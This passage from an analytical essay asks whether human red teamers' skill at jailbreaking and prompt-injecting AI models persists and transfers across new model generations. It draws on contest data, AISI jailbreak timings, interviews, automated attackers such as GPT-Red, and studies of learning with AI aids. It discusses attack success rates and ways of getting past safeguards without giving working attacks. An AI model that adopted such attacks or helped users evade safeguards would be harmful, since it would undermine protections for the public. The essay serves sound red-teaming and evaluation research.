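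The payment scheme makes this test unusually good at measuring individual ability. For each pairing of target and task type, OpenAI set aside a bounty of $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 in total, and divided it among those who succeeded. A worker who passed a successful attack to a colleague would therefore have to split the money. The researchers wanted to discourage sharing partly because it makes individuals look more able than they are.

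The published results pool all the workers together. Each worker was meant to attack ten combinations of target and task type, which would have produced 1,270 tasks, but the results cover only 804. Many workers must still have faced more than one target, so individual results could show whether those who did best on the base model also did best on the hardened one. The pooled figures are consistent with everyone becoming about a third as successful on the hardened model, or with a few people continuing to succeed while most failed completely. A company deciding whom to keep on its red team would want to know which happened. Neither pattern would be much evidence about training, because the workers were not taking a course whose effects the researchers could measure.

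*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzes a ten-day contest in which the safeguards grew more demanding from one challenge to the next. Two cybersecurity companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran the event. About 98 percent of active players solved the introductory challenge, while 34 percent solved the last of the 11, which had layered defenses and required several steps. Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that basic skills are widespread and that complex attacks are beyond most players.

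The fall from 98 to 34 percent exaggerates the difference somewhat. The researchers counted players as active only if they had solved at least one challenge, so the easiest challenge was almost certain to have a success rate near 100 percent. Of all 504 people who registered, 42 percent solved the first challenge and 15 percent solved the last. Of the 217 active players, 47 never opened the last challenge, and 44 percent of the 170 who did solved it.

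According to the published counts, 123 players solved all of the contest's first ten challenges, and 72 of them also solved the last, compared with only two of the other 94 active players. Players who beat the simpler safeguards were therefore more likely to beat the harder ones, although about two in five of those who solved the first ten challenges failed the last. Some of the 72 may have learned what they needed from the first ten challenges, while others may have arrived already able to solve all 11. The counts cannot separate these two groups.

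Experienced red teamers can also fail to fully break a new safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to attack a model guarded by classifiers, which are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single method that got detailed answers to nearly all of ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 estimated hours of work. By the stricter of two standards, no participant got answers to more than six of the questions.

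The veterans' skill may still have helped against classifiers. A pass-or-fail score is the same for someone who obtained six answers as for someone who obtained none, so it would miss any advantage the veterans had. The system was also an early prototype that refused far more requests than later versions, which made it a harder target than a product people would want to use.

### New kinds of harm

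The *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can vary between models and kinds of harm when the red teamer's contribution stays the same. One experienced red teamer specified 500 attacks, which the team ran unchanged on leading models from four companies. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The team found that 385 attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal attacks in biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers for the other four areas held steady or rose.

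The researchers also tested 1,000 attacks that a computer assembled at random from the same components. Of these, 6.3 percent were universal on Grok 4.5 and 1.8 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 77 and 46 percent of the expert's attacks. The expert chose components based on experience of what tends to work and did not tailor them to any one model. The result is a rare sign that a person's judgment, and not just an old attack, can be useful on more than one model. However, it comes from one person, who may already have known these models. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both the expert's attacks and the random ones scored zero, so testing only those two models would have given no evidence of the expert's skill.

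The harm category can matter just as much on a single model. Xander Davies, who leads red teaming at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of requests. A red teamer who moved from one of the other categories to biological misuse could look thirty times slower without having lost any skill.

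Red-teamers who have learned a favorite approach on one kind of task can also have reason to change it on another. In the prompt injection competition, participants succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts on agents that use tools such as email and online shops, and in 2.5 percent on agents that write code. When Dziemian and colleagues ranked the approaches that worked best in each of three settings, including agents that operate a computer through its screen, only one approach reached the top three in more than one setting.

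### How a score can fall while skill rises

Suppose Teresa, the pharmacist in the earlier example, tests a chatbot on 100 questions about medicines. It has weaknesses on 20 of them, and she finds ten. A year later she tests its successor on the same 100 questions. The developer has fixed all but four of the weaknesses, and she finds three of those. Her success rate has fallen from 10 percent to 3 percent, but she now finds 75 percent of the weaknesses instead of 50 percent. If the developer fixed the obvious ones first, she has improved by more than these figures show.

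The company knows only that Teresa found ten weaknesses and then three. She may have found fewer because the second version had fewer, or because it had just as many and she had forgotten much of what she knew. Beginners' results on both versions would help the company tell which happened.

The frozen attacks from the prompt injection competition worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 45 percent of cases and on the newer Gemini 3 Pro in 16 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the older model, since the researchers chose 344 of the 2,679 attacks because they had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none because they had beaten Gemini 3 Pro. But even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least about 37 percent of the other attacks also worked on it, compared with at most 18 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. Because the attack texts were identical, the drop did not come from attackers being out of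 practice, which a human team might suspect if its own success rate fell this much between the two models.

### One team across model generations

AISI's figures come closer than any of these competitions to tracking the same people across model generations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team more recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

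The roughly fortyfold difference between the first two models is hard to interpret as a measure of skill. The expert took ten minutes on the first model, using a weakness that was already public, and seven hours on the second, which included developing a new attack. Without a published method, the first model might well have taken hours too.

The team was changing as well. Davies says his team responds with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress. If so, the team that spent seven hours on the harder model was better equipped than before, and it might have taken longer with its methods from six months earlier. The team also has software that can send a model thousands of prompts, so some of its progress may come from its tools. *GPT-Red* (2026) makes this more plausible, since it reports that an automated attacker outscored human red teamers on average.

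Even so, Davies said in December 2025 that his team had been doing this work for two years and had broken every model it had tried to test. It broke at least one of them, the seven-hour model, by inventing a new method. This is good evidence that a specialist team that keeps practicing can keep up with new models, but it doesn't show how any one member would do after six months away. The record is for the whole team, which was recruiting at the time, so new members may have brought some of the ideas.

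### Veterans who selected themselves

The AISI team is also a highly selected group, and so are the experienced people in most competitions. Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the prompt injection competition, had earlier run a larger contest with AISI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports that entrants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Gray Swan gave cash prizes to 161 of the thousands of entrants and offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews with itself and AISI. These rewards give successful entrants more reason to continue than people who find nothing. When a new model appears a year later, the veterans who test it will mostly be people who did well on the old ones.

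This makes their success poor evidence that training transfers. Suppose 100 people take a red-teaming course, and a year later 20 of them enter a contest on a new model. If 12 find a serious failure, the success rate among entrants is 60 percent. But the other 80 may have stayed away because they found the work difficult. If only eight of those 80 would have succeeded, the rate for the whole class would be 20 percent.

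Even the 20 percent overstates what the course achieved, because some of these people would have succeeded without it. If 15 of the 100 were already good enough before the course, it accounts for only five of the 20 successes. Talent or earlier work in computer security could explain the rest. Contest records that list only entrants and winners would be the same whether the course had produced all 12 of its successful entrants or none of them.

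Repeated contests could eventually provide better evidence. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan holds periodic contests that anyone can join. Dziemian and colleagues plan further rounds of the prompt injection competition, with the latest models and new scenarios each time. If entrants keep the same accounts, the organizers could track individuals across generations of models, and could compare how returning entrants and those who dropped out scored in their first round. But returning entrants will face a new model and new scenarios at once. Repeating a few old scenarios in each round would make it easier to tell whether the model or the task had caused a change in an entrant's score.

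## Interviews with red teamers and the case for relying on tools

In three interview studies, researchers asked red teamers how they learned and what they did when an approach stopped working, which contest records don't show. Their answers also raise the question of whether it matters what people can do without tools if good tools are always available. A program should settle this before it pays for tests of lasting skill.

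### Learning while approaches stop working

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Some belonged to professional red teams, but most attacked language models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. They learned by trying things and by watching each other, posting their successes on social media and adapting ideas they found in group chats. One professional said that their team had begun with a framework from academic research, then started over and built new tools much as hobbyists on Twitter were doing.

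People mostly gained intuition this way. One participant described it as "being able to make snap judgments about what techniques will work". Most kept no organized record of their prompts or the models' replies, though many thought they should. People who keep their methods mainly in their heads might lose more during a long break than people with good notes, but the study didn't test this.

Developers were fixing weaknesses quickly, and participants saw approaches stop working from week to week, but none of them doubted that red teaming would continue to succeed. One could not recall their team ever failing. Inie and colleagues observe that specific techniques often go out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them, which may explain this confidence. If so, participants' skill was transferring even after their old prompts stopped working.

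Participants' confidence is weak evidence that such transfer happens. They were confident about red teaming as an activity, which could keep succeeding even if many individuals fell behind. The researchers also started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, so they were unlikely to interview anyone who had tried it, failed and lost interest.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, describe more constrained work. They interviewed 17 people in China, including company employees, contractors and university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience, and nobody had more than four years. Eleven of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. Participants called these tools inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One contractor used ChatGPT to write variations on test material, and the rest of the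 team adopted the method.

Some organizations gave their red teamers lists of forbidden keywords. At a social media company, four team members each monitored a different part of the list, and their discussions stayed within it. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand terms. People who work this way for a year will probably get good at checking a list, but they get little practice deciding what else might go wrong.

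Knowing a system well can also narrow what red teamers look for. One participant told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs that follow from the training, and become less creative. If that is common, experience with one model could hinder work on the next, much as knowing the breaststroke kick hindered swimmers learning the dolphin kick.

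The 22 participants in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* did another kind of work, building or reusing collections of test prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, and many had been doing this work for only a few months. Nineteen studied single exchanges with a model, so they got little practice at adjusting an approach over a long conversation. Those who reused a collection usually adopted its definitions of harm too. Exceptions included one participant who removed 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with the original researchers' labels.

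### What people say and what they do

Interviews are useful for finding conditions that a success rate doesn't show. A contractor in Ren and colleagues' study recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Someone who saw only that team's results might conclude that its members lacked skill.

However, an interview cannot measure skill, and people often find intuition hard to put into words. Inie and colleagues tried to get around this by asking participants to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. For the 2026 study, researchers read each participant's published work beforehand, partly to discourage idealized accounts. These precautions were sensible, but all three studies covered one period of participants' working lives. To learn about retention, the researchers would have had to watch the same people work again after a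 break.

People can also be wrong about how they work. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared what 41 people said with what they did during a 24-hour security contest at a university. The puzzles covered general computer security rather than attacks on AI, and participants could use an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. Before the contest, 80 percent said they worked with AI by trial and error, and most said they preferred to understand a command before running it. In the recorded conversations, the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle and ask the assistant to solve it. Participants rejected fewer than 1 percent of the commands it suggested, and typically came back with the output within 23 seconds.

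These people misjudged how they would behave within the next day. A red teamer's account of how she adapted to a new model last year deserves at least as much caution.

### How organizations prepare red teamers

Red teamers usually get a briefing and then practice on the job. OpenAI gives its outside testers instructions for each campaign. Some of the organizations that Ren and colleagues studied relied on people early in their careers. One government project had six junior red teamers and 17 senior engineers defending the system, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Interns take what they have learned with them when they leave, so these programs may have more reason to care about how fast newcomers learn than about how long they remember.

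People can also practice online at Crucible, a free site run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to break protected AI systems in puzzles of varying difficulty. The site offers sample code for automating attempts, and the organizers of official competitions at Black Hat and GovTech Singapore used it in 2024. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 400 days of Crucible's records, covering 1,674 users and 214,271 attempts on 30 puzzles.

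Those records may already contain some evidence on transfer. Dreadnode replaced the model behind some puzzles during the 400 days, so it could check whether people who had beaten the old version did better than newcomers on the new one. Mulla and colleagues mention the replacements as a chance to study how weaknesses changed, but their analysis doesn't follow individual users from one model to the next. The data would come from a committed minority of users, since the median user tried two puzzles and made 18 attempts.

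Neither this analysis nor OpenAI's account of its outside testing reports a test of how well people performed after a break or on an unfamiliar target. Organizations may run such tests without publishing them.

Some researchers want learning to be one of the purposes of red teaming. The HEARTS workshop, *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), was part of CHI, a large academic conference on how people use computers. It invited people to Barcelona in April 2026 to discuss how to expand red teaming while protecting testers' expertise and well-being. *Scaling Human-Centered AI Red Teaming*, a statement by Han and E submitted to the workshop, proposes treating red teaming as a learning environment. Testers would get feedback, time to reflect and progressively harder work, so that each campaign would improve their judgment as well as find failures.

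The proposal is reasonable but includes no data. Han and E point out that research on learning offers well-established methods for developing expertise, but those methods might need adapting for a task whose target keeps changing. Feedback alone may also not be enough, since the live scores in Walter's experiments did not lead people to the approaches that worked best.

### The case that unaided skill matters little

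Companies pay for red teaming to learn how their models fail. If a tool finds more failures than a person does and will be available for every campaign, the person's success rate without it may matter as little as an accountant's speed at long division. On this view, testing staff without their tools measures a skill the program will never need.

The Crucible records give this argument some support. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for users who worked entirely by hand. Nine of the 33 people who tried one puzzle solved it, and all nine used automation. Yet only about 5 percent of efforts to solve a puzzle involved any automation, so most users may have missed an advantage.

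The size of that advantage is uncertain. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged eight, so part of the gap may come from persistence. Mulla and colleagues also sorted the sessions partly by number of requests, initially labeling those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after five attempts counted as a manual failure. On the other hand, the researchers did not assign anyone to either method, and people had more reason to automate hard puzzles than easy ones, which would make automation look less effective than it was.

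The two groups also overlapped, since the user had worked by hand in 187 of the 347 efforts counted as automated. These mixed efforts succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for purely automated ones. People may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, so the gap doesn't show that human involvement lowered the success rate.

Crucible's users had to set up their own automation. GPT-Red, an AI agent that OpenAI trained to attack other models, does much more of the work itself. It trained against models that were learning to resist it at the same time. OpenAI then tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the prompt injection competition described earlier, which were not part of its training. According to *GPT-Red*, an ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the human contestants when it couldn't test an attack before submitting it. GPT-5.5 did better when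 it could experiment on the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to people, because GPT-Red could test drafts privately and only its final attack counted. If the human figure includes every attempt by contestants, as the competition's overall success rate did, then failed drafts lowered the human figure but not GPT-Red's. Still, OpenAI has published a test of whether GPT-Red's ability carries over to new scenarios, and no one has done the same for a trained human red teamer.

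The security contest also supports relying on tools. Tang and colleagues gave AI agents working alone the same puzzles as the human teams. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and used under $100 of computing, while the human teams had 24 hours. The agents ran on models that are now well out of date, so current ones would probably do better.

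### How well the reply holds up

Defenders of human skill reply that people still choose the targets, judge the outputs and notice new kinds of harm. They add that tools can refuse requests, become outdated or narrow the search. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

People still choose the targets, at least in the published work. When OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, the researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practice on and three objectives. GPT-Red achieved all three. The researchers had already decided that changing prices or canceling another customer's order was worth testing. That decision takes knowledge of the business and its customers, but may not require any skill at writing attacks.

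The claim about judging outputs is harder to assess. Most practitioners in the 2026 interview study trusted human judgment more than AI judges, and eight of the 22 had people check at least some results. One complained that the same AI judge could give different scores to the same prompt. But these are opinions about accuracy, not measurements of it. People also have to look for a tool's mistakes to catch them, and the contestants who ran nearly every suggested command seldom looked.

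There is less evidence that people notice new kinds of harm. *GPT-Red* cautions that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that the agent has not explored, but OpenAI did not test this. The interviews contain a few examples. In one, a practitioner asked a model in two languages whether using a phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry. A tool that checks for a fixed set of harms in English would miss this difference, though people who inherit their harm categories from old collections may miss it too.

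Red teamers do sometimes lose access to AI tools or have their requests refused. OpenAI cut off one academic lab's access to its models because the lab's red-teaming research had generated harmful content. In the security contest, the assistant sometimes declined to help, and 91 percent of the errors caused by its safety restrictions occurred in conversations with people who had little experience of using AI. More experienced users seem to have known how to ask for legitimate help without triggering a refusal, a skill that an unaided test would not measure.

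GPT-Red's results show that a tool can become less effective against newer models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4 percent of the time against that model in scenarios like those of the competition. GPT-Red had not necessarily become a worse attacker, but a company that relied on it alone would learn little about the weaknesses GPT-Red cannot find.

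This doesn't show that people would have done better. OpenAI also reran attacks that human contestants had written in the competition, and none of them worked on GPT-5.6. But those attacks were old, so to compare people with GPT-Red on the new model, OpenAI would have had to ask skilled red teamers to try new attacks on it.

Tools can also narrow the search, as keyword lists did for some of the people in China. Early versions of OpenAI's attacker often settled on a few kinds of attack when they trained against a single model, and OpenAI got more variety by training them against many models. GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations and on requests for forbidden content, so a red-teaming program that used it for everything would cover those areas less well. But tools can also widen the search, as some of the practitioners who tried PersonaTeaming found when they had run out of ideas.

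Most of this evidence is about how useful people are when they have tools, so it doesn't establish that they need to be good without them. The security contest comes closest to linking unaided skill with aided performance. The highest scorers reported knowing a lot about both security and AI. An expert who reviewed a sample of the conversations thought that knowledgeable players did well because they told the assistant what they suspected and what they had already found. On hard puzzles, players who knew little about security tended to pursue a wrong idea for too long. If the expert is right, people's own knowledge affects how much they achieve with a tool.

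That evidence is limited because people rated their own knowledge and nobody took an unaided test. Tang and colleagues also suggest that experience with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge, but they measured that experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so anyone who scores highly on it is hardly new to security. The finding also rests on very few people. Tang and colleagues report that 64 percent of those with little security knowledge but much AI experience had intermediate to high scores, yet their other figures allow for only three people in that group.

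### Which decisions depend on unaided skill

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what its red team can find with every tool it has, because real attackers will use tools too. Aided results are also the right basis for choosing between two tools or estimating how many people the next campaign will need. These results should come from tests on the current model and its safeguards, since GPT-Red's record against older models would have been a poor guide to its results on GPT-5.6. Unaided scores could mislead the company in these decisions, because someone who writes mediocre attacks may be excellent at directing a tool.

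Unaided skill matters when a tool is likely to be missing. An outside lab that needs a developer's permission to use a tool should know what its staff could do if they lost access. They may not have to work without any tools, since a weaker substitute will often be available, but it may be much less effective. In the security contest, the best agent's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 when it ran on a weaker model. The lab would learn most by testing its staff with the tools they would still have.

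Training decisions also depend on unaided results when the aid is temporary. If Teresa's company plans to withdraw its templates after a month, it needs to know how beginners perform without them to judge whether a month is enough.

Suppose the company asks Teresa to check the verdicts of an AI judge. It should test whether she can recognize dangerous advice before seeing the judge's rating, since she adds little if she simply agrees with it. She can use other aids, such as her reference books, because a pharmacist would normally look up a dose and the company only wants to know how well she judges without the AI. The company may need to repeat the test, because people who rely on AI for a long time may become worse at working without it.

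Hiring is a harder case because no existing tool is good at defining new categories of harm or designing the next tool. A company hiring for that work might expect unaided ability to matter, but it could also test candidates with their usual tools on an unfamiliar target. Adding an unaided test would be worthwhile only if it identified good candidates whom the aided test missed, and none of these studies compared the two.

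## Experiments that take the help away

Researchers in psychology and education have often given one group help with a task, taken the help away, and compared that group with people who practiced without it. Red-teaming studies lack this test. The tasks include solving fraction problems, writing code and comforting someone who has lost a job, so the results apply to red teaming only by analogy.

### How an aid can take the place of practice

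Suppose one of Teresa's prompts fails. Without aids, she has to work out what went wrong, recall what has worked before and plan another attempt. If a tool immediately suggests a new prompt, she can skip these steps. She will probably succeed more often that afternoon, but she will mostly be practicing how to choose between suggestions. If she then loses the tool, she will have to do the skipped steps herself, with little practice at them.

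In the 1980s, psychologists made a similar argument about feedback on physical movements. Their guidance hypothesis, mentioned earlier, is that constant feedback can make people depend on it. In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army, Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) proposed that such people may never learn to detect their own errors. This does no harm in training, where they get feedback, but a soldier on a smoky battlefield may not be able to see whether a shot has hit.

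In Schmidt and Shapiro's first experiment, students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to take exactly 550 milliseconds. Students in one group learned their time after each of 102 attempts. Those in another group made as many attempts but learned their time only after every third, and they improved more slowly during practice. Two days later, when nobody got feedback, the second group tended to be more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schmidt and Shapiro report clearer benefits in experiments where people heard their results only after a whole set of attempts.

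The hypothesis is in textbooks, but the evidence for it now looks weak. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 papers covering 2,228 people and found that less frequent feedback had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or later. Most of the studies were much too small to detect a modest effect, so the hypothesis could still be right. An earlier meta-analysis by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) found the predicted pattern only in particular laboratory tasks with extensive practice. Results from individual experiments also conflict. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning an arm movement retained it better with constant feedback than with feedback half the time. In the balance task in *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*,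 only people who got feedback on 67 percent of attempts improved.

These results make the National Research Council's findings on feedback, described earlier, less certain than they seemed in 1991. They give a red-teaming program little reason to hide a live score to help people learn. But Marschall and colleagues conclude that trainers don't need to give feedback after every attempt.

### Fading and experience

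Fading is meant to help beginners without making them dependent on the help. With worked examples, a trainer first shows a complete solution, then leaves out one step, then more, until the learner solves the whole problem. In red teaming, a beginner might start with a full transcript and an expert's commentary. The trainer could then stop the next transcript before the expert's final change of approach and ask the beginner what she would try.

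It is difficult to know when to remove a step. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule from human tutoring, in which the tutor gives more help after the learner fails and less after she succeeds. Some tutoring software follows a version of this rule by bringing back a worked step when the learner's accuracy falls. The rule is harder for a chatbot to follow because the user may ignore its question or fix the problem without replying. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) adds that generative AI constantly adjusts its help, making it hard to tell when a learner could manage without help. A cruder solution is to choose the moment in advance. The software in *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) restricts the help a learner can request once she starts an independent attempt.

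Hou and colleagues built a programming tutor that starts by asking a question, gives stronger hints if the learner doesn't use its help, and finally makes the decision for her. As soon as she uses the help, it returns to the lightest level. They had 131 adults try this tutor, an unrestricted assistant and a tutor meant only to ask questions. The adaptive tutor demanded as much of people as the question-only one but frustrated them less. It gave away a full answer in one session in 16, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor. These results cover only the sessions themselves, so they can't show whether people programmed better afterwards.

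Giving too little help also causes problems. In one study that Hou and colleagues review, half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's restrictions when they could. In another, pupils with a tutor that only asked questions went from doing the minimum to refusing to work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which direct feedback led to about three times higher odds of revising than prompts to reflect. Novices often did nothing with the prompts. Beginning red-teamers who have never made a chatbot fail may also get little from being asked what they think went wrong.

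People need less guidance as they learn more about a subject, and guidance that helps a novice can hinder an expert. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. One explanation is that an expert has to read the guidance and reconcile it with what she already knows, which takes attention away from the task. A template that helps a beginner get started might therefore slow down someone who has been red teaming for five years.

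An aid can help experts more than beginners. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good about a draft. If red teaming is similar, experts might learn more than beginners from the same suggested prompt.

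### Trials in which people did worse without the help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI tutors in high school mathematics. The trial took place at a large school in Turkey in the fall of 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions. Some students practiced with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

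According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later test. Students with the hint version solved 127 percent more practice problems, and their test scores matched those of students without AI.

The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but they produced no detectable gain, even though students more than doubled their success in practice. A school that looked only at practice would have ranked the hint tutor first, the ordinary chatbot second and no AI last. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, so asking them wouldn't have corrected the ranking.

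*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people closer to red teamers in age and occupation. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, 52 software engineers, most of them junior, wrote code with a programming library they had never used, then immediately took a quiz without AI. Those who had used an AI assistant for the coding averaged 50 percent on the quiz, while those who had coded by hand averaged 67 percent. The gap was about three quarters of the typical spread of scores between people (d = 0.738). The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

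The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. People working by hand had run into more errors and had to fix them, and the researchers suspect that this taught them to debug. The guidance hypothesis predicts something similar, though the evidence for it in movement studies is weak. The result also suggests that aids might most weaken a red teamer's ability to read a failed attempt and decide what to change.

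*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved a series of problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by people who never had it | Effect size (d) |
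|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. They dropped 26 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the group with it. In the second experiment, they excluded people using an unaided test at the start, and the effect fell by more than half but remained statistically significant.

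Some of the harm came from people giving up more often. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent for the others. In all three experiments, the extra skipping would explain only about half the gap in solved problems, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Persistence could matter more in red teaming, where most attempts on a strong model fail. However, these participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so they had less reason to keep trying than a professional would.

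All of these effects came from short periods of help, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such trials do not establish a lasting loss of skill. It also cites an experiment in which people did better with AI but no better or worse once it was removed.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports one of the few delayed tests. Students who used AI got better grades on a programming task (89 percent, against 69 percent for students without AI) but remembered less of the content. They scored 41 percent on a quiz straight afterwards, while students without AI scored 53 percent. Two days later, the scores were 39 and 52 percent. The gap stayed about the same because the AI group had learned less to begin with, rather than forgotten faster. A trial that Fan summarizes found a similar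 result after a longer delay. In that trial, 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

### Trials in which people learned from the help

Contractor and Reyes found that ordinary AI tools helped people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed AI in some sessions and forbade it in others. Everyone then took a test without AI.

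Students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, a measure comparable to d. A week later it was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and the students who had been free to use AI also wrote better unaided essays. About 30 percent of them had chosen not to use it, so the average effect on those who did was probably larger.

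The design may explain why this trial had a better result than the others. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but students with AI spent less of it writing and used some of the time saved to read and search for information. The students also knew that their pay depended on what they learned. Shen and Tamkin's programmers knew about their quiz too, but the researchers encouraged them to work as quickly as possible. A company that wants red teamers to learn from an aid might therefore do better to give them a fixed amount of time than a target number of successes, though no trial has tested this directly.

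*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gain when AI commented on people's own attempts. The 968 participants each had three conversations of about four minutes with a chatbot playing someone in distress, and wrote every reply without help. Between conversations, some received comments from an AI coach on what they had just written, some watched two short videos, some did both, and a control group did neither.

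The coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55, and both together by 1.26. Each conversation involved a new person, and often a new kind of trouble, so participants had to apply the advice to a situation they had not practiced. Only 1.3 percent of conversations in the coached group contained a full phrase the coach had recommended, though 26 percent contained at least three consecutive words from one.

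Practice alone did very little. About 3 percent of the control group improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 22 percent of those with the coach. One reason may be that people couldn't see their own mistakes. After their conversations, 87 percent said they had shown understanding well, but an AI judge agreed in only 9 percent of cases. The feedback gave people information they couldn't have come up with themselves, so in this case it probably didn't replace a skill they would otherwise have practiced.

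There are two reasons to be careful with the size of this gain. First, the coach and the AI judge used the same model and the same list of six good and bad habits, so people were learning to do what raised their scores. Human raters did tend to prefer the higher-scoring conversations. Kumar and colleagues estimate that a rater would prefer the conversation after coaching about two-thirds of the time, but their results for gaps of one and five points in score suggest a figure nearer 60 percent. Second, the whole experiment took about 20 minutes. People used the advice in their next conversation, but nobody knows whether they would remember it a month later.

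Some studies have found benefits even from help that contains the answer. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (274 participants), people who saw worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent on mathematics questions, compared with less than 2 percent for people without help. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that adults kept some of their gains from an AI assistant when they answered follow-up questions without it. The researchers do not call this learning, because the questions came immediately and did not include a new task of the same kind.

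### The help people get and the work they do

Several of these trials seem to support the idea that AI does harm when people let it do the thinking and does good when they don't. In Anthropic's account of the programming trial, the researchers sorted 24 people who had the assistant into six patterns of use. The 12 who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged about 33 percent on the quiz. The other 12, who asked for explanations or about concepts, averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people who had coded by hand.

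Similarly, Contractor and Reyes found that gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor, while students who had it write for them lost their advantage. The second group probably had fewer than ten people.

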